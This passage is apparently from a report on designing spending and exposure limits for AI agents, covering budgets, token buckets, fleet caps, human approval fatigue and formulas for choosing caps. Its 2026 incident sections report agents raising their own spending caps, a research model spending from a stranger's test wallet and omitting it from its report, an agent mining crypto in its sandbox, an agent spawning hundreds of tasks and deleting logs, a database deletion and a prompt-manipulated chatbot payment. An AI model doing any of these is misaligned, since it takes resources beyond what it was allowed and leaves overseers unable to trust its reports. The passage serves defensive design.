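Each subtask gets a budget only once, even if the agent restarts it, renames it or makes a new plan. If the budget runs out, the subtask may draw on the recovery fund, which never refills and allows a fixed number of attempts for the whole job. If each failure brought a new budget, an attacker could keep causing failures to get more budget, much as a thief can keep emptying a hot wallet that staff keep refilling.

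Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, also found that the limit on repairs has to cover the whole job. In their system, a failure late in a job can send work back to an earlier step. If each step had its own repair limit, two steps could keep sending work back to each other indefinitely. Each step also has a maximum number of attempts, so a job with *R* repairs allowed takes at most (1 + *R*) times the sum of those maximums. For example, a job with four steps, five attempts allowed at each step and two repairs could take up to 3 × 20 = 60 attempts.

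Chen and colleagues tested their defence on simulated customer-service tasks, comparing an agent that had token budgets with the same agent without them. These are the results for the strongest version of each attack, using the model Qwen3.8-Flash.

| Attack | Tokens per task, without and with the defence | Tasks completed, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Very long tool output | 912,800 and about 211,000 | 3 percentage points lower with the defence |
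| Useless text added repeatedly | 274,700 and 212,800 | 57% and 43% |
| False error messages | 218,300 and 207,200 | 43% and 48% |

Without an attack, the versions with and without the defence both completed 76% of tasks and used almost the same number of tokens. The defence was very effective against long outputs but made little difference to the cost of false errors.

Averaged over all strengths of each attack, the agent completed 55% to 64% of tasks with the recovery fund and only 21% to 31% without it. An attacker who can't push spending past the budget may still stop the work by using the budget up. The comparison agent had no token budget, so the experiment didn't measure how much better this system is than a simple cap on each job.

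### What fails if someone deletes the check?

A limit can appear in a program's settings without having any effect, as Bhardwaj and colleagues discovered in their own system. The system runs an AI agent repeatedly until a separate program accepts the result or the agent reaches a limit. All 69 tasks in their catalogue had a time limit, which the software validated, displayed before each run and recorded afterwards. But the software compared the limit with elapsed time only between attempts. One task with a limit of 120 seconds spent more than 300 seconds on a single attempt, until an unrelated default setting stopped it.

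The tests had missed this because they used a demonstration program that finished each attempt in about 0.4 seconds and never came near the limit. Fixing the check also revealed that most of the time limits were too short, which nobody had noticed while they went unenforced. Sixty-five of the 69 tasks allowed 60 seconds for ten attempts, or six seconds each, but real agents took a median of 48 seconds per attempt.

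Bhardwaj and colleagues concluded that they should have asked of every limit, "what test fails if I delete the enforcement?" If no test fails, the developers have no evidence that the limit works. The team now has a test that limits a run to two seconds. Without the enforcement, the run lasts 60.1 seconds and the test fails.

They also set aside part of each time limit for the agent to write a summary of unfinished work. An agent with a 960-second limit and a 60-second reserve has to stop working after 900 seconds. The limit doesn't cover the program that checks the agent's work, which can take another 960 seconds, so the whole run may last up to 1,920 seconds.

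The owner of an agent wallet can run a similar test by setting a limit of $1 and trying to pay $2. If the payment fails, the owner should remove the limit and try again, because an empty wallet or a wrong address would also have stopped the payment. The test usually requires real money, because Circle's limits don't work on test networks, where the coins have no value, and Coinbase checks its dollar limit only on the main networks.

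The owner should also try several payments at once, since a limit that stops one payment of $2 may still let through three simultaneous payments of 90 cents. Approving a $2 allowance is another useful test, because it moves no money at first but lets someone else collect the $2 later.

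## 2026: how far limits held when agents went wrong

An exposure limit caps what an agent can lose only if the agent cannot change the limit, reach other resources or do harm that the limit does not cover. In 2026, AI agents did all three, sometimes by mistake and sometimes knowingly.

| What went wrong | Within the agent's reach | Limit in force | Lost | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February: a trading agent gives away far too many tokens | At least $442,000 in tokens | None that stopped the payment | $442,000 at the quoted price | No recovery reported |
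| April: a programming agent deletes a company's database | The database and its backups | None that stopped the deletion | 30 hours of service | The data, apparently in full |
| May: an outsider tricks a chatbot linked to a wallet | At least $174,000 in tokens | None that stopped the payment | $174,000 | About 80% |
| June: a research model spends from someone else's test wallet | No money of its own | No permission to spend | Test tokens with little real value | No repayment reported |

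These losses are tiny compared with the exchange thefts, but the public record is probably incomplete. METR, an AI-testing organisation, compiled its list *Documented AI Agent Incidents* mostly from public reports, and warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe cases. Cases where limits worked are also underreported, because a blocked payment seldom makes the news.

### Agents that can change their limits

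*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell et al., 2026), a study from Cornell Tech and Yale published in October, found that nine of the ten AI models tested sometimes raised their own spending caps. The test wallet held 10 USDC, a thousand times its daily cap of 0.01 USDC. If an agent can raise its cap, only the balance limits the loss. Circle, whose wallet the researchers used, has since added a warning to its documentation.

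The wallet's balance is therefore the more dependable of the two limits, as long as nothing refills it automatically. *Best Practices When Using AI Agents in Crypto*, a guide from Ledger, which sells devices for storing keys, recommends giving an agent a separate wallet with limited funds, much as Fireblocks does.

Breckenridge and colleagues also studied how to verify that a person had approved a change. They proved that if an owner communicates with a wallet company entirely through a computer that the agent controls, no procedure can accept an honest owner's approval and also reject every approval the owner did not give. A stronger password or a longer code does not change this.

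To remedy this, they propose a trusted device outside the agent's control. The agent must also be unable either to read what the device shows the owner or to forge what the owner enters on it, and a similar condition applies between the device and the wallet company. Their prototype uses a phone app in which the owner approves each request with a button press, fingerprint or face scan.

Their proof does not cover whether owners understand what they approve. Bybit's signers had separate hardware devices and still approved the wrong transaction. An owner who presses "approve" dozens of times a day may also stop reading the requests.

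A limit that exists only in an agent's memory is weaker still, because the agent can lose track of it. Nik Pash built a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde to turn $50,000 of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, into $1 million. In February 2026, a user on X asked the agent for 4 SOL. According to Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026), the agent sent about 52.4 million LOBSTAR tokens, worth roughly $442,000.

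ChainCatcher reports that the agent had meant to send 52,439 tokens, a thousandth of the number it sent. One suggested explanation is a misplaced decimal point. Pash says an error forced the agent to restart, after which it recovered its personality from its logs but not its knowledge of the wallet's balance. In this account, it then mistook its entire holdings for a small budget that it was free to spend.

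Either way, a limit of $1,000 per payment, enforced outside the agent, would have allowed the intended gift of about $442 and stopped the actual one. The recipient sold part of the tokens for about $40,000. The true loss is hard to state because anyone selling 5% of a small token's supply at once is unlikely to get the quoted price for all of it.

### A wallet that nobody was managing

On 4 May 2026 an outsider tricked Grok, xAI's chatbot, into ordering a payment of 3 billion DRB tokens from a wallet linked to the chatbot. Bankr, the service that had created the wallet, confirmed the manipulation in a statement quoted in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. The tokens were worth about $174,000 at the time, though AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* puts them at about $200,000.

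Bankr's founder said about 80% of the funds came back. The remaining 20%, roughly $35,000, was still in dispute. A group representing the token's community called the incident theft and said the attacker had offered to return 80% only after its members obtained his personal details. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* points out that the recovery depended on what people did after the payment rather than on limits set before it. A limit per payment or per day could have reduced or prevented the loss.

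It is unclear who would have set a limit. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and its founder said that this wallet had no administrator at xAI. Bankr offered account owners optional controls, such as restrictions on what software could do with a wallet, but these were little use to an owner who may not have known the wallet existed. A default limit would protect such a wallet without anyone having to choose it, but it would have to cover every token the wallet might hold. Circle's default of 100 USDC a month counts only USDC and EURC, so the same rule would not have stopped the transfer of the DRB tokens.

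An earlier version of Bankr's software had blocked this kind of instruction, but the developers left the block out when they rewrote the program. A test that checked for the block would have alerted them before release. They have since added a stricter block. Knight Capital lost a safeguard in much the same way.

### An agent without money finds some

Unlike a hot wallet, an AI agent that needs money for a task may go looking for more coins. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a case that OpenAI found among its own research models and published in October.

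On 26 June, a model updating a cryptocurrency trading app had to get its code running on Sepolia, a version of Ethereum for testing software. Users pay Sepolia's transaction fees in test tokens. The model's instructions gave it neither a funded wallet nor permission to spend tokens. It tried and failed to get free tokens from services for developers. It then checked 362 addresses with publicly known recovery phrases, which work like passwords, and found one with enough tokens to pay the fees.

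OpenAI's logs show that the model considered whether it had permission to use the account. It decided that spending the tokens was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It finished the task and left the unauthorised spending out of its final report. OpenAI discovered this on 25 September, when it audited earlier runs.

OpenAI had in effect given the model a balance cap of zero, and OpenAI lost no tokens. The loss fell on whoever had put tokens in the account. The usual way of checking a spending limit, reviewing payments from OpenAI's own wallets, could not have revealed the problem. The delay in detection is also worrying, because in 91 days an agent with the token bucket from the earlier example could spend about $219,000.

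The incident is weaker evidence about whether a model would take real money. One reason the model gave for using the tokens was that they had no value, and it might have reasoned differently about someone's savings. But it decided on its own to use the tokens. According to Grigera Naón, OpenAI considered this reasoning the main risk, because a model that trusts its own view of what is harmless may act without asking the owner. Such a model may also be wrong about what is harmless.

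Marino and Juels describe a broader danger, that an agent whose final aim has nothing to do with money may still try to get some because money helps with almost any goal. They argue that the ability to control cryptocurrency should itself count as a dangerous capability, since people readily exchange it for goods and services, including the computing power an agent would need to copy itself. The June incident supports only a modest version of this argument, because the model looked for enough tokens to finish its assigned task and there is no sign that it tried to get more.

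An agent may also turn another resource into money. *AI compromised sandbox to mine crypto without prompting on its own initiative*, a forum post that quotes a paper by an AI development team, describes an agent in training that used some of the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency (doing calculations for a blockchain in return for coins). The team received security alerts and at first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. A spending limit would not have stopped the agent, because it was earning money. A limit on computing could have reduced how much processing power the agent diverted, but it would have applied equally to mining and legitimate work.

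Keeping an agent away from other people's resources therefore requires limits on what it can connect to, as well as on what it can spend. OpenAI has added protections that keep models off the internet during similar tests, and alerts for its security staff if a model goes online without permission. A shopping agent cannot work offline, but its owner can let it contact only certain shops and payment services, and can keep other passwords and keys off its computer. These precautions make it harder for the agent to find money, though it may still find some through a permitted website.

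### Harm that a spending limit doesn't count

In April 2026 a programming agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's main database and the backups stored with it. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, describes the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

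According to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent had misinterpreted a routine task. The resulting outage lasted 30 hours and disrupted PocketOS and its customers. Deleting data costs almost nothing, so even a one-cent spending limit might not have prevented the deletion. Limiting the number of deletions would not have helped much either, because one was enough, just as one approval was enough at Bybit.

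A delay is a better defence here. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway, the cloud company that stored the data, restored it, apparently in full. Railway then broadened its policy of waiting 48 hours before carrying out a deletion. This works like a Bitcoin vault, since the owner has two days to notice a mistaken deletion and cancel it. The agent must not be able to skip the delay, and the owner needs a copy to work from in the meantime.

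Leaks are harder to put right, because nobody can make the recipient forget the information. A spending limit won't prevent them either, because sending a file costs so little. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company rated two of them as critical and did not discover or disclose those two until months later.

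A company can apply an exposure limit to information by counting records instead of dollars. Suppose a customer-service agent normally opens 50 customer files a day. With a limit of 100 files a day, a compromised agent could leak at most 300 in three days, even if the company has a million customers. This count is a good measure only if the records are roughly equally important, and one file containing every customer's details would defeat the limit.

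An agent can also commit its principal to future payments. With a limit of $100 a month, it could sign a two-year contract at $50 a month. The first payment is within the limit, but the principal now owes $1,200. The limit would have to count the full $1,200 when the agent signs.

The full amount of some debts isn't known at the start. An agent that sells borrowed shares has to buy them back later at the market price. If it sells ten shares for $10 each and the price rises to $40, it receives $100 but has to pay $400, so it loses $300. At $100 a share, it would lose $900. A $100 limit on purchases would not cap the debt. The broker would have to refuse such trades, or demand enough money in advance and close the position before that money ran out. If the broker allowed the trade, a sudden jump in price could still leave a debt.

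Other people may bear the losses instead of the principal. Marino and Juels are particularly concerned about smart contracts, because an agent can publish one for a small fee and the contract may keep running after someone shuts the agent down. A fraudulent contract can then continue to attract victims. Marino and Juels call for research on safeguards, including kill switches for smart contracts.

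Some of these harms could therefore have their own limits, such as a cap on how many records an agent can open or contracts it can sign. For others, the only sensible limit is to withhold the permission altogether. An agent that answers customers' questions does not need to be able to delete a database or publish a smart contract. In such cases, Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege is more useful than a dollar limit.

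### Two hundred agents with the same flaw

A token bucket that allows $500 at once and $100 an hour limits one agent's loss to $1,100 if someone stops it after six hours. If a company runs 200 such agents on the same model, a message that tricks one may trick the rest, and the company could lose 200 × $1,100 = $220,000 in the same six hours, even though it might have expected only a few agents to fail in any year.

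Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The average loss is the same whether or not the agents tend to fail together, but a very large loss is much more likely if they do.

| | Agents fail independently | One flaw affects all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per year | $2,200 | $2,200 |
| Chance of at least one failure in a year | 87% | 1% |
| Loss each time | $1,100 | $220,000 |
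| Chance of losing more than $11,000 in a year | Less than 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |

A company whose agents share a flaw may see no losses for years and conclude that its limits are adequate. If the agents failed independently, the company would have small losses to learn from.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, managed three or more agents at once at some point each week. An agent may also start others by itself. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports that a Codex agent turned a single request into 826 additional tasks in July, at an estimated computing cost of $78,000. The agent reportedly had no spending cap and deleted most of the logs.

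Cross's report appeared on a minor news site, and its details are less certain than those of the incidents that OpenAI itself has described. If the figures are right, the tasks averaged about $94 each. A limit of $100 per task would have allowed up to $82,600 of spending across the 826 tasks, so it might have saved very little. A single budget of $1,000 for the original request and everything that followed from it would have saved about $77,000.

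The same solution works for a fleet of 200 agents. The company can keep each agent's bucket and add a shared one that counts all their payments. If the shared bucket allows $5,000 at once and $1,000 an hour, the whole fleet can lose at most $11,000 in six hours, a twentieth of the previous maximum.

A fleet limit need not interfere much with ordinary work, because agents doing unrelated jobs rarely all have large expenses in the same hour. The individual limits add up to $20,000 an hour, but if each agent spends $4 an hour on average, the fleet spends $800, which is within the fleet limit. When many agents suddenly spend their maximum at once, a shared flaw is one likely reason, so reaching the fleet limit should also alert a person.

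The individual limits are still necessary because, without them, one faulty agent could use up the shared allowance and leave the other 199 unable to pay for anything. With both kinds of limit, it would take ten faulty agents to use up the fleet's $11,000. Anyone who can make that many agents misbehave can still stop the others from working, but the company loses far less money than it would without the shared limit.

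A company can also make its agents less alike. It could install a new version of the model on ten agents and wait a week before updating the rest, so that a flaw that appeared quickly would affect only those ten. Knight Capital did the opposite when it removed the working code from its seven healthy servers and caused them to misfire too. A gradual update does not help when an outsider discovers an old flaw that every agent already has. Running half the agents on a different company's model would help in that case, unless both models had the same flaw, but the company would have to maintain two systems.

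None of this covers agents that belong to different people. If 100,000 owners kept Circle's default limit of 100 USDC a month, and their agents all used a model with the same flaw, an attacker could take up to about $10 million in a month. Each owner would lose at most about $100, and many might not notice. Only a company that handled payments for many of the owners could see or cap the total.

### Limits that agents earn

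An owner may give a new agent a low limit and raise it as the agent builds a good record. Banks do much the same with new credit-card customers, which makes "bust-out" fraud possible. The fraudster pays every bill on time until the bank raises the limit, then spends as much as possible and disappears.

A good record can show that an agent is probably not careless, but it provides little evidence about whether the agent is waiting for a higher limit before it misbehaves. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 90% chance that an agent is reliable, a 9% chance that it is careless and gets 1% of its payments wrong, and a 1% chance that it will behave perfectly until its limit is high enough. If the agent then makes 500 payments without a mistake, the chance that it is careless falls from 9% to under 0.1%, because a careless agent would manage this less than 1% of the time. The chance that it is waiting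 rises slightly, from 1% to 1.1%, because a waiting agent would also have made all 500 payments correctly.

Tests before deployment have the same weakness if the model can detect that it is being tested, because good results may then show only how it behaves under observation. Anthropic acknowledged on its alignment research blog that its evidence was "far from enough to confidently rule out subtler forms of evaluation awareness", the term for this kind of detection.

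This problem remains hypothetical for AI agents, since none of the incidents above involved an agent that waited for a higher limit. But the research model that used the test wallet left the spending out of its report, and its record looked clean for three months. An owner who raises limits based on an agent's record should at least take that record from the signing system and other independent logs, not from the agent's own reports.

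Even with better records, an owner can't tell what an agent plans to do later, but can decide in advance on a spending ceiling that good conduct will never raise. Suppose a company could afford to lose $20,000 to one agent and would take up to three days to notice a problem. It uses a token bucket that holds one day's allowance and refills at the same daily rate. With a daily limit of *L*, the agent could spend *L* at once and another 3*L* as the bucket refills over the three days. The total is 4*L*, so the limit should never exceed $5,000 a day.

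The company could start at $50 a day and double the limit each month. Without a ceiling, the limit would reach $51,200 a day after ten months, and the agent could take more than $200,000 before anyone stopped it. With the ceiling, the limit would stop rising in the seventh month. A patient agent could still misuse everything the limit allowed, but the company would survive the loss however badly it had misjudged the agent.

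Slower increases would also make it less attractive for an agent to wait for a higher limit. Companies replace their models often, and an agent that had to behave well for two years to reach a useful limit might not be running by then. A new model should not inherit the limit its predecessor earned, even if it takes over the same wallet and job, because it may behave quite differently and did not make the payments in the record.

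Because the 200 agents all run one model, their 200 good records are little better than one as evidence against a flaw or hidden aim that they all share. If each agent earned a limit of $5,000 a day, the fleet could lose $4 million in three days, even though no single agent lost more than the company thought it could afford. If the company can afford to lose only $20,000 in total, the limit of $5,000 a day has to apply to the whole fleet.

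## What a limit costs in usefulness, and how to set one

A limit of $5,000 a day for 200 agents leaves an average of $25 each. If each agent needs $40 a day, the fleet needs $8,000, and the limit blocks more than a third of that spending. The owner can leave jobs unfinished, have people approve extra payments, or raise the limit and accept more risk.

### Tasks that run out of budget

In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), Nabi, Alam and colleagues gave an AI model 136 short programs to repair, four times each under every condition. The model repaired 73.5% of the programs with almost no limit on tokens, and 53.5% with a cap of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. The cap cut average use from 10,088 tokens a run to 630.

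Removing the cap would therefore repair another 20 programs in every 100, but each extra repair would take about 47,000 tokens, compared with 1,179 for a repair under the cap. The cap is too tight if a repaired program is worth more than 47,000 tokens to the owner.

On a smaller set of programs, the researchers tried caps that allowed about one, two and four attempts, and the model repaired 63%, 71% and 82% of the programs, respectively. A weaker model repaired 11% of its programs without a cap and none with a cap, so a cap that only lowers a good agent's success rate may make a poor agent useless.

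Telling the agent about its cap did not help. It repaired 57.9% of the 136 programs when its instructions included the cap, and 60.7% when they included an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The experiment used two fairly small open models and limited tokens rather than money. A spending limit differs because a shopping agent with $40 left can't buy a $50 item however efficiently it works.

Counting the runs that a budget stops can exaggerate the harm it does. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) reports on 60 runs, 21 of which ended because the agent had used up its 5 million tokens. When the researchers repeated those 21 runs without the stop, some agents did much better, but most still fell short for other reasons. One agent had declared its task complete with only a partial set of answers and nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

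Agents can also mismanage a sufficient budget. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong et al., 2026) puts a price on every action, such as 18 units for a keyword search and 260 for a deep research tool. Three models that chose among these tools answered only 3.9% to 24% of the questions correctly within budget. Two overspent on most of the easy questions. The third, GPT-5.4, tended to give up early. On one question that needed deep research, it spent 228 of its 480 units on ordinary searches, which left too little for the research tool, and then gave no answer. When the researchers raised its budget enough to pay for deep research, it used the tool in only 3% of cases.

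Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *BAGEN* that leading models overestimated how much work their remaining budget would cover and kept using it on tasks they were unlikely to finish.

Newer models handle small budgets better. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) had 12 models buy data from simulated sellers with real USDC. The models succeeded in 304 of 324 runs that mainly tested budgeting, but in only 205 of 312 that involved dishonest sellers. In one task with a budget of 2.4 cents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid twice for the same document and spent 1.3 cents in total. Claude Opus 5.5 refused the second charge and bought the document elsewhere, but spent 2.2 cents, so a lower spending limit would have stopped Opus, the better buyer, first. The study did not vary the budgets, so it doesn't show how many tasks a tighter limit would block.

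A limit is more useful if it blocks the payments that are most likely to do harm. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, simulated an agent that handles refunds and other customer requests. Before each risky action, the system set aside a sum to cover the damage the action might do. If the remaining reserve was too small, the system held the action back, for example by preparing a draft for a person to approve. Chen counted wrongly refusing customers as a loss, because otherwise a system that blocked everything would have scored best.

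| Reserve | Share of the agent's authority it could use | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | $13 |
| 200 | 40% | $42 |
| 400 | 63% | $52 |
| 700 | 77% | $147 |
| 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

Raising the reserve from 200 to 400 let the agent do much more and increased losses by $10. Raising it from 400 to 700 gave a smaller gain in what the agent could do and increased losses by $95. With a fixed cap on each action, the agent could use 75% of its authority, but losses were $287, nearly as much as with no limit. The simulation had only five invented scenarios, so the amounts mean little, but an owner could draw up the same kind of table from real records.

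### Waiting for approval, and approving without looking

Asking a person to approve payments above a limit lets more tasks continue, but the agent has to wait. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who reviewed code from AI agents on GitHub. The median wait for a review was 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews and 13.5 hours in the later half. At 13.5 hours each, three approvals in a row would take more than a day and a half.

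The reviewers also became less demanding of the agents' code. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. They did not become more lenient towards code written by people in the same projects. The agents may have improved, which would make it reasonable to approve more of their code, but the study did not measure its quality directly.

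Permission prompts are more like payment approvals, because someone has to decide before the agent acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of such prompts. Most of the requests were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless. The company therefore hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

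An automated check caught 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting that check, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects. Still, the decline during a session is a strong reason not to ask too often. Such a check also needs an exposure limit, because the 11% of commands it misses could do any amount of damage.

People who review an agent's work carefully may still approve its requests with little scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely.

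Other users stop reading approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found 80 in which users had let the agent act without asking for approval. In another 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the user's files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may come from tiredness or pressure to finish, so a tool should not treat them as a sign of trust.

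A refusal may also lead to more requests. In a test with a real database, Chen's *Insuring Every Action* found that three models proposed an average of 1 to 2.4 more risky actions after the system first refused one. A tight limit can therefore lead to more requests than there are payments above it.

Suppose a thief tricks an agent into requesting a $900 payment. One owner reviews every payment, and this is the sixtieth request of the day. Another reviews only payments above $500, and this is the fifth. If people noticed bad payments as often as Anthropic's testers noticed dangerous commands, the first owner would have about a 5% chance of stopping the theft and the second about 17%. The second owner also needs a limit on the daily total, in case the thief splits the payment into smaller ones that avoid review. Even 17% is poor protection, so neither owner should count human approval as a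 firm limit.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same argument with two imaginary safety systems, one that sends a reviewer five actions a day and another that sends five hundred. The second nominally provides more oversight but produces a worse result. Reviewers may also disagree about what is risky. In the study, reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.52).

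How much human review an agent needs is hard to predict from its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. In *Beyond Code Generation*, Bhati (2026) argues that owners should budget for reviewers' time as well as money and risk, and match the amount of review to the risk of each task.

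An agent restricted in advance needs less attention while it works, but someone has to maintain the restrictions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that a sandbox, which isolates an agent from the rest of a computer, needs new settings for each new capability.

No published study appears to measure how often people approve payments requested by AI agents, how many legitimate payments a limit blocks, or how the number of tasks agents complete changes with the dollar limit. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reports that three-quarters of the adults surveyed in the US, the UK and Canada were uncomfortable with an agent paying on its own, even within limits they had set. Wallet companies could fill much of the gap by publishing how many payments their limits block and how many of those the owner later allows.

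### A square-root rule for the cap

In 1952 the economist William Baumol asked how much cash a person should withdraw at a time. Large withdrawals reduce the interest earned, while small ones mean more fees and trips to the bank. The slides *The Transactions Demand for Cash* (2016) list his assumptions, which include steady and perfectly predictable spending.

The same reasoning gives a cap for an agent's wallet, with theft in place of lost interest. Suppose the agent spends *D* dollars a day, each refill costs *a* dollars in fees, staff time and delay, and there is a chance *q* each day of losing the whole balance. With a cap of *C*, the wallet needs *D*/*C* refills a day. If a thief always takes a full wallet, the average daily cost is

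*aD*/*C* + *qC*.

Raising the cap reduces the first part and increases the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

*C* = √(*aD*/*q*).

Baumol's formula has a 2 under the square root because the cash earning no interest averages half of each withdrawal. The wallet formula omits the 2 because a patient thief can wait for a refill and take the full balance.

With invented figures of *D* = $1,000, *a* = $2 and *q* = 0.001 (one loss every 1,000 days on average), the best cap is √(2 × 1,000 / 0.001), or about $1,414.

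| Cap | Refills per day | Cost of refills per day | Average theft per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10 | $20.00 | $0.10 | $20.10 |
| $1,414 | 0.7 | $1.41 | $1.41 | $2.83 |
| $10,000 | 0.1 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $10.20 |

In this example, the very tight cap costs the most of the three. Its real cost may be even higher if a person has to approve ten refills a day and gradually stops checking them. Because the cap grows with the square root of spending, an agent that spends four times as much needs only twice the cap.

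Refills may be dangerous as well as inconvenient, as in the exchange model of Jain and colleagues. If each refill has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exposing a $1 million reserve to a thief, the average cost of a refill rises by $10, from $2 to $12, and the best cap rises to about $3,464. If the same risk applied to only $10,000 of the reserve, the added cost would be ten cents and the best cap about $1,449.

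Real spending is less regular than the formula assumes. Alvarez and Lippi (2007), in *Financial Innovation and the Transactions Demand for Cash*, found that households' handling of cash did not match models of this kind, which leave out the wish to keep some money in reserve. An agent that usually spends $1,000 a day but occasionally needs $3,000 for one purchase can't make that purchase under a $1,414 cap. The owner could raise the cap permanently, but approving each large purchase separately would put less money at risk.

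### A model in which a larger budget never lowers risk

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) instead gives an agent a budget of *K* attempts at a task. Each attempt has a chance *s* of completing the task, a chance *g* that the agent safely stops or asks for help, and a chance *e* of an "escape", meaning an action that takes effect outside what the owner allowed. Otherwise the agent tries again. The chance that an attempt ends the run, *h*, is *s* + *g* + *e*, plus the chance that a monitor, if there is one, shuts the agent down.

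An agent makes its first attempt for certain, its second with probability 1 − *h*, its third with probability (1 − *h*)², and so on. Each attempt it makes has a chance *e* of an escape. If these chances stay constant, adding them up over *K* attempts gives the total chance of an escape:

*F* = (*e*/*h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)^*K*].

For example, let *s* be 10%, *g* 8% and *e* 2%, so that *h* is 20%. These figures are invented too.

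| Attempts allowed | Escapes | Task completed | Agent stops safely | Budget runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 10.0% | 8.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 24.4% | 19.5% | 51.2% |
| 10 | 8.9% | 44.6% | 35.7% | 10.7% |
| No limit | 10.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% | 0% |

Every extra attempt is another opportunity for an escape, so a larger budget never lowers the risk. The owner therefore chooses a tolerance, ε, and the formula gives the largest budget that stays within it:

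*K* = ln(1 − ε*h*/*e*) / ln(1 − *h*), rounded down.

For a tolerance of 5%, this is ln(0.5)/ln(0.8) = 3.1, so the agent can make three attempts. If the tolerance is at least *e*/*h*, here 10%, the agent can make any number of attempts. With several agents, the tolerance has to apply to their combined chance of an escape. If 20 independent agents each have a 4.9% chance of an escape, the chance of at least one escape is about 63%.

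With a limit of three attempts, the agent completes only 24% of its tasks. Making escapes less likely is a better way to recover the lost work than raising the tolerance. Bouke splits *e* into the probability that the agent tries something outside its permissions and the probability that its environment lets the action succeed. If better isolation halved the second probability, *e* would fall from 2% to 1%. The agent could then make 14 attempts within the same 5% tolerance and complete about half of its tasks. There seems to be room for such improvements, since the environment allowed the action in 20 of the 22 real incidents that Bouke reviewed.

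The square-root rule gives a best cap because it includes two costs, one that falls as the cap rises and one that grows. Bouke's formula covers only escapes, with no penalty for leaving a task unfinished, so the safest budget is zero. The owner accounts for usefulness only when deciding how much risk to tolerate.

Giving completed tasks a value doesn't by itself produce a best number of attempts. If the chances stay constant, every attempt has the same average value, so the agent should continue without limit if that average is positive and never start if it is negative.

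If some tasks are impossible and the owner can't tell which, there can be a best number of attempts to allow. Suppose a completed task is worth $10 and an escape costs $50. Half the tasks are possible, with a 30% chance of success on each attempt, and every attempt has a 2% chance of an escape whether or not the task is possible. An attempt is worth $2 on average if the task is possible and −$1 if it is not. After two attempts without success, the chance that the task is possible has fallen from 50% to about 33%. A third attempt is then worth slightly less than $0 on average, so the best budget is two attempts.

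Impossible tasks seem to be especially risky. Bouke calculated from developers' figures that agents coordinated with one another outside their permissions about 47 times as often on tasks they never solved as on tasks they solved. In 13 of the 22 incidents, agents kept going instead of stopping.

Owners can't yet calculate a reliable budget this way. None of the 102 safety evaluations Bouke examined reported everything needed to estimate the chances, and 79 counted running out of budget as an ordinary failure. The chances may also change with the budget, for example if an agent takes more risks when it has only one attempt left.

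### The cheapest cap or the largest affordable loss?

Minimising average cost takes usefulness into account. A company that can afford to lose $20,000 has no reason to give that much to an agent that needs $50. The method also tolerates moderate errors. If the true chance of theft in the earlier example is 1% a day instead of 0.1%, the $1,414 cap costs $15.56 a day, compared with $8.94 for the best cap, $447. The tenfold error in *q* therefore raises the cost by about three-quarters, which is undesirable but tolerable for an agent this small.

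Expected loss also helps set a limit on spending for prevention. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, a company should spend no more than about 37% of its expected loss on security. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies their result to controls on AI agents. With a cap of $1,414 and *q* at 0.001, the expected loss is about $516 a year, so the owner should spend at most about $190 a year on making theft less likely.

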